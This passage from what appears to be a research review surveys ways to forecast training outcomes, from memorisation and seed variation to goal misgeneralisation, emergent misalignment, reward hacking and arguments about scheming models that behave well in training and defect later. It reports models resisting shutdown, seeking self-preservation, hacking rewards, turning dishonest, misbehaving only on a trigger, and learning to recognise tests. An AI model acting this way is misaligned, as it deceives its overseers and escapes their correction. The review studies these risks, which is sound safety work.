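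Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that required carrying a one. In the group with the most carrying, only 51% of the examples required it, compared with 97% when they split the loss by direction. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of examples that shared a grammatical pattern, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

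So far this is a way to examine a finished run. It needs closely spaced checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment) and repeated calculations of the loss's curvature, which would take a great deal of compute for a large model. But it shows that a smooth loss curve is poor evidence against abrupt changes in the model.

### Which sequences a model will memorise

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. A developer whose data include personal information would want to know before training whether the model will memorise a particular passage, and they can't work that out from an average rate of memorisation.

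In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) counted a sequence as memorised if a model given the first 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. They tried to predict which sequences the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorise, using either smaller Pythia models or its own early checkpoints. Precision is the share of predicted sequences that the final model memorised, and recall is the share of its memorised sequences that were predicted. The compute column is based on the assumption that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

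| Predictor | Compute, as a share of the final run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, fully trained | 0.6% | 96% | 20% |
| 1.4 billion, fully trained | 12% | 93% | 55% |
| 12 billion, early checkpoint | 16% | 92% | 50% |
| 2.8 billion, fully trained | 23% | 91% | 66% |
| 6.9 billion, fully trained | 58% | 88% | 80% |
| 12 billion, middle checkpoint | 58% | 91% | 71% |
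| 12 billion, late checkpoint | 86% | 94% | 92% |

Recall matters most to this developer, because each sequence the prediction misses is a possible leak. The 1.4-billion-parameter model missed 45% of the sequences that the large model memorised. Because precision is high, the large model will almost certainly memorise a passage that the small one has memorised. If the small model has not memorised it, the developer can conclude very little.

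In their 2026 position paper on training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues write that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models do. The table supports this only for checkpoints late in the run. For similar amounts of compute, the smaller models have higher recall. The comparison is approximate, because the analysis of checkpoints covered only the first 23 million training sequences. An early draft of the 2023 paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The corrected version concludes that the two methods are similarly ineffective after accounting for compute.

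### Evidence that runs converge

Other evidence suggests that different training runs produce similar models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released the Pythia runs with ten seeds per size that Baherwani and colleagues later used. Average benchmark scores were generally consistent across seeds at each model size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and both had loss spikes during training.

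Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read parts of speech, names, topics and other linguistic properties from the models' internal activity. The amount of information available to these classifiers also followed a similar course in every seed, rising most between about steps 1,000 and 10,000.

Individual answers agreed much less between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. A forecast of the average score can therefore be accurate for every seed while two models disagree on more than a third of the questions.

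Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks come to represent the world in similar ways, even when they have different architectures or are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that this result depends on how one measures similarity.

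Whether two networks count as similar can depend on the measure. Suppose one network places three items at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 2.5. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a measure based on nearest neighbours gives perfect agreement. A measure based on relative distances does not, because the second gap is nine times the first in one network and only 1.5 times the first in the other.

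Even if two runs learned similar representations, they could still behave differently. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 models from the same pretrained weights, and so from the same initial representations, but the fine-tuned models gave different outputs for the same sentences.

### How many seeds are enough

If an outcome occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

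1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an outcome that occurs in one run in ten, 28 seeds give a chance of 94.8% and 29 seeds give 95.3%.

| How often the outcome occurs | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| One run in 2 | 5 |
| One run in 5 | 14 |
| One run in 10 | 29 |
| One run in 100 | 299 |

If an outcome occurs in one training run in ten, three seeds have only a 27% chance of showing it at least once, and ten seeds have a 65% chance. Marin used three seeds for its Delphi runs at 10²² operations. All ten of the 160-million-parameter Pythia models learned to continue the digits, but this is consistent, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

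Noticing an outcome takes fewer runs than measuring how common it is. If 3 of 29 runs show it, the 95% interval for its true frequency is about 2% to 27%. The calculation assumes that the forecaster has a test that detects the outcome whenever it occurs.

Repeating a large run this often usually takes too much compute. Training Delphi's largest model 29 times would use about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Marin's 535-billion-parameter run. Forecasters can instead repeat just the fine-tuning stage, as McCoy and colleagues did, but this leaves out variation that arises in pretraining. They can also train a smaller model with many seeds, but the spread may change with size. Zhao and colleagues trained models of two depths, with 80 seeds each, to turn statements into questions. They scored the models on sentences where the grammatical rule and a simpler rule give different answers.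 With three layers, the scores formed a single cluster around 70%. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%, and more three-layer runs would not have revealed this split.

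## Predicting unsafe behaviour and learned goals

Unsafe behaviour matters most on inputs unlike the training data, where even models whose training runs differ only in their random seed can behave differently. For years researchers mostly discovered such behaviour after training and then explained it. Several groups have since tried to predict it, and some have measured how often their predictions were right.

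### Running right in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the right end, so an agent that aimed for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that just ran right.

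When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further.

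An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it quite often, so success rates need a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The agent could have gained the extra 3.6 points just by avoiding lava and monsters, so its success rate of nearly 60% was no evidence that it was seeking the coin.

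Researchers had foreseen this kind of failure. Two of the other experiments in Langosco and colleagues' paper follow proposals that Barnett made in 2019 and Hubinger in 2020. In the experiment based on Hubinger's proposal, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the one based on Barnett's, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. After training in mazes where keys were scarce, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

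The details were harder to foresee. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that coincide with the reward during training and are easier to learn. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but they couldn't have predicted this from the general expectation without knowing whether colour or shape is easier to learn. They also couldn't have used it to predict how much variety in training is enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. In the cheese mazes, the agent kept using location when the cheese's position varied within a region of the corner, until that region was quite large.

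It can even be unclear which goal to attribute to an agent. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood at the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the character ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

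Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure by the model's behaviour, without assuming that the network represents a goal. In the new setting, the model's behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one, and the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. The definition also covers language models. They gave DeepMind's Gopher ten example dialogues in which the model's part was to request the values of two unknowns and then evaluate an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before answering 8.

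In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. A developer who knew that deployment would include long stretches without monsters could have predicted the problem and fixed it. Often, though, nobody knows in advance which difference between training and deployment will matter.

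### Risk statements across 255 models

Scaling laws are one possible way to predict unsafe behaviour in larger models. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three datasets, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations per model. They tested the models on 154 sets of questions about risky behaviours and measured the average probability that each model gave to the risky answer. They grouped the questions into five clusters and fitted a power law to the ratio between each cluster and a reference cluster, self-improvement. The exponent shows whether the gap between the two grows with compute.

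Self-improvement, influence over others and self-replication became more likely as compute increased, while scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction by people) mostly did not. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of each changed for every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training data | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile, openly licensed text | 0.00 | −0.03 |
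| DCLM, filtered web text | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC, web and synthetic text | +0.02 | −0.39 |

These changes are tiny. All the probabilities stayed close to 50%, so the models barely preferred one answer to the other. Even over another four tenfold increases in compute, the steepest trend in the table would lower the probability by only about 1.6 points. The models also had no post-training, so the result is weak evidence of how an assistant built from one would act. It is evidence that pretraining on more compute does not by itself make a model endorse scheming, at least in this range, but the trends were fitted to existing results and have not been tested as forecasts.

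### Emergent misalignment

Post-training has produced the larger surprises. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also began giving toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

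In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. A forecaster who had inspected only the code in the answers would therefore have made the same prediction for the harmful dataset and the educational one, and been wrong about one of them. In a further variant, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the fine-tuned model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

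Later work has found high rates of misaligned answers with other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports datasets. The models gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside those subjects, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned.

Other results look much milder. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Model size and severity had a correlation of 0.67. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), reported rates depend on the dataset, the model and the training setup,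 and models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in different ways. A rate measured in one setup is therefore a poor forecast for another.

The plausible prediction that a model better behaved before fine-tuning would resist the effect also failed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one that was trained on extra text about aligned AI and was misaligned much less often at the start. All four became misaligned to a similar degree after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

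### Guessing side effects from the data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list more cases. A model trained on outdated bird names took on the persona of someone in the 19th century. Another model, trained on sequences of numbers written by a different model, picked up that model's hidden traits. A dataset for business skills turned out, after deployment, to have made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

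Reinforcement learning can have such effects too. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in production training led to broader misalignment. As with insecure code, the context in training seems to matter. When developers explicitly ask for the undesirable behaviour in the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, models generalise less from it. One proposed explanation is that training puts less pressure on the model to change when the behaviour already follows from the request.

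Only dozens of examples were known, so Ye and colleagues automated the search for more. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and encouraging drunk driving. Their programs looked for datasets of about 150 ordinary-seeming examples that would induce one of these behaviours in a small model. The programs found 6,575 such datasets, and 72% of them induced the intended behaviour in all five other models tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters.

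They then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the behaviour that each would induce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of 168 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials on the same datasets. Most of the datasets induced several of the eight behaviours, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

These results are less impressive against a better baseline. About 67% of the datasets in the study made the model resist shutdown more often, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave it. If only the behaviour that the search targeted counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. By this stricter standard, the language model detected something in the data that the researchers mostly missed.

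The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to guess, so people would probably guess better on ordinary data. The effects were often modest, and some did not recur in repeat fine-tuning runs.

### A forecast before fine-tuning

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of advance prediction so far in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination of model, dataset and failure mode, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

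Their forecasting method combines four numbers, all available before the target model is fine-tuned:

1. How often the failure mode appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs of other models.
2. How consistently the dataset pushes toward this failure, as judged by a language model that searches through the data.
3. The highest such score for any failure mode, which measures how broadly harmful the data are.
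4. How often the target model already shows the failure.

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, learns the weights from past runs. Chen and colleagues fitted it to 12 weaker models and tested it on the 5 most capable ones, using datasets left out of the fitting. The table shows how often each forecaster ranks a case where the failure emerged above one where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

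| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression on the four numbers | 0.80 |

The regression ranks risks fairly well, but its probabilities are less informative than its ranking suggests. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134. The failure emerged in about 22% of test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.172. The regression's score was about 22% lower than that constant forecast's. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

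Most of the regression's information came from a score for the breadth of harm in the data, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. A developer could use this score to decide which datasets need a closer look, but it is less useful for predicting the particular way a model will misbehave. The evidence is also limited to supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and to multiple-choice questions.

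### When one trait changes another

A developer who trains a model for a harmless trait may want to know what else will change. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time, for 24 traits, and measured the effect on the other 23. They then compared ways of predicting these side effects by rank correlation, where a score of 1 would mean that a method put all the effects in the right order.

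| Prediction based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Asking the same model for the trait in its prompt | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
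| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

The best method requires fine-tuning other models first, which is practical if they are small. Changing the prompt requires no training and did nearly as well. The third row suggests that much of the change has little to do with the trait in the training data. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average change across traits closely followed the difference between the model and its base version (correlation 0.88), as if almost any fine-tuning undid part of its earlier post-training.

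Some side effects were counterintuitive. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, although human psychology would suggest the opposite. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Each run used a single seed, so the size of any one effect is uncertain.

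Side effects also depend on the training method. Under reinforcement learning, they had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with those under supervised fine-tuning of the same model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports much better predictions of how features change during reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.9993 between predicted and observed changes. That figure mostly reflects one large change at the start of training, without which the correlation was 0.897. These predictions also covered only short stretches between the checkpoints of a run, which is a much easier task than forecasting from the data alone before training.

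### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed using a model's internal activity to predict how training will change its traits. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. It is calculated as the model's average activity when its answers show the trait minus its average activity when they don't. To screen a dataset, one can feed the training answers to the model and measure how far its activity lies along this direction. If the average is 1.0 for the training answers and 0.2 for the model's own answers to the same prompts, training will probably push the model toward the trait.

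This assumes that different traits show up as usefully different directions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked seven traits in models during fine-tuning and found that most of the change lay along a single axis. After a correction for overlap between traits, that axis still accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. Leaving out any one dataset hardly changed its direction. A single number may therefore be enough to warn of a general drift toward misalignment, but a forecaster can't use it to predict which of the seven traits will become a problem.

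A second limitation, more serious for screening data, is that a method can predict which test questions will be affected without distinguishing between datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a measurement taken before fine-tuning to predict how much a model's preference for misaligned answers would shift on each test question. The correlation was about 0.8, and was already that high at step 20 of 375. However, the measurement for one dataset predicted the effects of another nearly as well. It identified the questions on which the model's preference shifted easily, but did not distinguish insecure code from the educational control. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that a model's activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. Such methods can help developers choose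 test questions, but deciding whether to use a dataset requires comparing datasets.

Adding a persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning can also defend against a trait, because training then pushes the weights less in that direction. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) tested whether a vector for one trait would protect against training on another, using "evil" and "sycophantic" data. The similarity between gradients, measured on the model before fine-tuning, predicted how well this worked. The result is promising but tentative, because the study covered only two traits.

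### Predicting the effect of removing data

Researchers use data attribution to try to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. It becomes a forecasting method when they use it to predict what would change if they removed those examples and retrained. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse what would happen on average if a developer reshuffled the data and retrained with how much each example influenced one particular finished model. The answers differ because data seen late in training have a larger influence.

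The influence function, a standard tool, estimates the effect of removing a training example by using the example's gradient and the curvature of the loss around the final weights. Suppose a model is a single number that learns the average of 100 values, fifty of them 3 and fifty of them 5, so it ends at 4. For one of the 5s, the influence function predicts that removal will lower the number by 1/100, and the true change is 1/99. But adding up the predictions for all fifty 5s gives a fall to 3.5, while retraining without them would give 3. Estimates that are excellent for single examples can therefore be badly wrong for a large group, and developers may want to remove large groups.

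Retraining is the best test of these forecasts. Chen and colleagues used their forecasting signals to help a language model find and remove suspect examples from 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. On multiple-choice questions, all four models showed a smaller increase in misalignment than when trained on all the data. But the results were mixed when compared with randomly deleting the same number of rows, so part of the benefit may have come from training on less data. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error.

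### Extrapolating rare behaviours

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. A developer might try a thousand prompts before release, while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompts that come closest to causing a failure to estimate the risk.

For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model's output shows the behaviour, even if it is far below 1%. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the most dangerous one in n prompts

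−ln p ≈ c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. They fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts each cause the failure with a probability p of at least 0.00012, and the top 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 0.0012. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9 to 6.75. Two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts should each cut it by another quarter, to about 3.8, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should cause the failure about 2.2% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one output each would probably have found no failures.

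Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on choices between a safe and a misaligned action. For the second test, they wrote 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in various fields, and asked it questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

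| What they forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests likely to draw out a key harmful detail | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but a minority of very large errors raised that average, and 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. When the forecast covered a hundredfold increase, from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Underestimating the highest risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the tail method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

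The longest extrapolations in these tests covered about three powers of ten, while going from a thousand prompts to a billion covers six. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. People trying to break a model change their approach when it fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test that case. Because the method needs outputs from the finished model, it can help developers decide whether to release a model but not whether to train it.

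## Arguing from inductive bias to goals

Forecasts of unsafe behaviour mostly come from records of earlier runs or from tests of a finished model. Neither is much use for predicting a goal that no model has yet shown, or one that would lead a model to behave well during tests. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict a network's goals from the inductive biases of training alone.

Most of the debate is about scheming, also called deceptive alignment. A scheming model behaves well during training because this helps it pursue some other goal later, when it has more freedom. A model with the goals its developers intended would give the same outputs on every training example. The training data therefore can't favour either model, and which one training produces depends on the inductive bias.

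### Simplicity and speed

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argues that the bias favours scheming. He assumes that developers train on tasks so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly:

- An internally aligned model has the intended goal written into its weights.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it.
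- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and does what the developers want in order to get through training.

Hubinger treats each model as a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models all need much the same world model and planning procedure, so they differ in complexity only because of their goals. The internally aligned model has to encode everything the developers want, and the corrigibly aligned model needs an accurate pointer to what they want. The deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal, because it works out what the developers want while it runs. Its simplicity advantage grows as the developers' intentions get more complicated.

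A bias toward fast computation would work against deception, because a deceptive model has to reason from its own goal to the behaviour that training rewards. Hubinger doubts that this will help much. He cites an experiment on translation models in which the smallest models that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. He infers that developers who want good generalisation will move away from such a bias. The experiment varied model size, which is only a rough proxy for how much computation an algorithm needs.

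All this assumes that training reaches much the same result whatever path it takes. Hubinger also considers the opposite case, which the hundred copies of BERT support. Early in training, a network learns proxies for the intended goal, such as a crude detector of gold coins. Later it has learned more about what the developers want than its proxies capture, and gradient descent can improve performance by making the network use that information.

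Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to the intended goal, but the pointer is hard to get right. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if the duckling sees a person first. Training could instead turn the proxies into long-term goals. A model that wants gold coins for ever and understands its training already has a reason to behave well for now. Hubinger thinks this second change is smaller, and that training would then have little further effect on the proxies.

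He concludes that deception is the likely default in either case, but does not know how strong the bias is. He expresses its strength in bits, where each bit halves the probability of the aligned model relative to the deceptive one. If the deficit is 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against the aligned model, and a modest change to training might overcome it. A deficit of 10,000 bits might require a completely different way of training.

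Hubinger expects that developers could catch some early deceptive models by giving them what look like safe opportunities to misbehave, but that later models would learn to recognise such tests. It would count against his view if models that understood their own training never took these opportunities, even before they could tell a test from real use.

### The size of the advantage

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) agrees that a schemer can probably have a simpler goal than an aligned model, but suspects that the difference is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, using at most 1% of its parameters. Each concept then needs no more than about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

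A schemer saves even less, because it has to understand honesty to pass as honest. It saves parameters only on the label that specifies which known concept is its goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), a 50-bit label can identify any of them. If each bit takes one parameter and the intended goal has a label of average length, a simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters out of a trillion. Carlsmith adds that scheming may need extra parameters, for example to judge when to defect.

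Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how simplicity affects training. A simpler goal may improve performance by leaving more parameters free for other uses, in which case 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter. But the bias may also exist before training, as in the experiments with randomly drawn weights. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a 50-bit advantage means odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. If each extra bit lowers the probability by only 7%, the odds are about 38 to 1. Nobody has measured how strong this bias is for goals, so Carlsmith's calculation does not establish whether the advantage is small.

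The simplicity argument also has an odd consequence. If training selects strongly for simple goals and the path it takes does not affect the result, the model should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, regardless of what it was trained on. In Carlsmith's example, if that goal were "maximise hydrogen", even a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with it.

Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. The agents in the goal misgeneralisation experiments learned goals closely related to their training, such as running right or collecting keys. Those agents were far too limited to scheme, so they do not refute the argument. It would be stronger evidence against the argument if capable models also kept learning goals that had been prominent in training.

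### The description language

A goal's length in bits depends on the language used to describe it. In this invented example, two languages have different basic vocabularies, and each extra bit halves a goal's probability.

| Goal | Length in language A | Length in language B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise hydrogen | 15 bits | 25 bits |
| Be helpful | 20 bits | 10 bits |
| Odds | 32 to 1 for hydrogen | 32,768 to 1 for helpfulness |

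In language A, the description of hydrogen is 5 bits shorter than the description of helpfulness. Language B has a short word for helpfulness and none for hydrogen, which shifts the difference by 20 bits. Helpfulness is then 15 bits shorter, and the forecast reverses.

A standard theorem guarantees that changing the language changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to specify a translator between the two languages. This constant makes little difference for very long descriptions. But a translator could easily take thousands of bits, so when the descriptions of two goals differ by only 5 or 50 bits, the theorem does not rule out that a change of language would reverse which one is shorter.

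The relevant language is the network's own set of learned concepts. Carlsmith imagines them in a numbered database, with the easiest to specify first. If the intended goal is at location 12,634 and some goal that would motivate scheming is at location 100, the second has a label about 7 bits shorter, which favors it by odds of roughly 126 to 1. But nobody has such a list for a real network, and its order would depend on the training data. A model trained on many examples of helpfulness might store that concept at location 50, and the scheming goal's advantage would disappear. Carlsmith similarly argues that if prominence in training makes a goal simpler, this also helps the intended goal.

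Defining the simpler goal as the more probable one does not solve the problem, because the claim that training favours simple goals is then true by definition and predicts nothing. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity".

A researcher could estimate the relevant lengths by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model toward different goals and counting how many examples each needs. Goals that the model learns from fewer examples are, in effect, shorter in its own language. If intended goals needed as few examples as arbitrary long-term ones, the simplicity argument for scheming would lose its main premise. Large and consistent differences between goals built from familiar concepts would count against Carlsmith's view that the differences in length are tiny. The test would only show which behaviour the model had learned, though, and a schemer could behave the same way for other reasons.

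### Counting goals

Some arguments for scheming count possible goals instead of comparing lengths. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, a draw from it will probably be an X. For scheming, the argument is that almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to behave well in training, while only a few specific goals would make it a non-schemer, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously until someone explains why training would avoid them.

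Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function chosen at random from those that fit the examples would get about 0.005% of the other sums right, whereas real networks learn to add numbers they have not seen.

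Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data, so limits on what they can represent don't explain why SGD finds good functions either. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail in this way, and their weights were often close to those of the good networks that SGD finds. In one case, the bad networks scored below 53% on a two-class test where SGD's solution scored 98.5%.

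Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

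In the discussion of their essay, defenders of counting arguments reply that one should count programs or settings of the weights, not functions. Suppose every program has 10 binary digits. If a function needs only 4 of them, the other 6 can take any value, so 64 programs compute it. Only one program computes a function that needs all 10. This way of counting favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks generalise.

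With this correction, the counting argument survives the addition example, but it becomes an argument about simplicity. A critic in the same discussion asks what counting adds once simplicity determines the weighting. To count goals, we would need to know how many settings of a network's weights produce each one, and nobody has come close to working that out.

Steven Byrnes gives a different answer, which doesn't depend on what is counted. Most functions that fit the addition examples would fail on new sums, so an ordinary test exposes them. A capable schemer would pass that test whatever its goal, because it has a reason to give the right answers. The success of today's methods on held-out data is therefore weak evidence about goals. Byrnes accepts that counting also provides almost no evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. His argument applies only to a system that already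 has long-term goals and understands its situation, so it can't show that training will produce one.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a separate goal to count. They treat goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, and expect training to produce many context-dependent habits. They imagine a hospital system that generates thousands of plans for an operation and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a lawsuit. Generating more plans would lead it to ones that exploit errors in the risk predictor, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, and probably not to blackmail. The CoinRun agent is a real case in which the goal is ambiguous, since its critic assigned high value to the wall at the end of the level but the agent ran straight through it.

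If Belrose and Pope are right, forecasting a model's goals amounts to forecasting its behaviour from patterns in the training data. Repeated scheming by models whose training neither rewarded it nor included examples of it would be strong evidence against their view.

Training a capable model from many random seeds could also help distinguish these views. If goals are effectively drawn roughly evenly from a huge pool, they should differ widely from seed to seed. If training strongly favours the simplest goal, nearly all seeds should produce the same one, even when it has little to do with the data. Belrose and Pope's view implies goals that resemble the behaviour in the training data. The main difficulty would be identifying a goal that a model had reason to conceal.

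### From functions to policies

Spectral bias is about how quickly a function varies, and distributional simplicity bias is about which statistics of the data a network uses. Scheming is a property of a policy, the way a system chooses its actions across many situations, and it also depends on why the system acts as it does. A theorem about frequencies has no variable for motive, so any argument from these biases to scheming needs an extra step.

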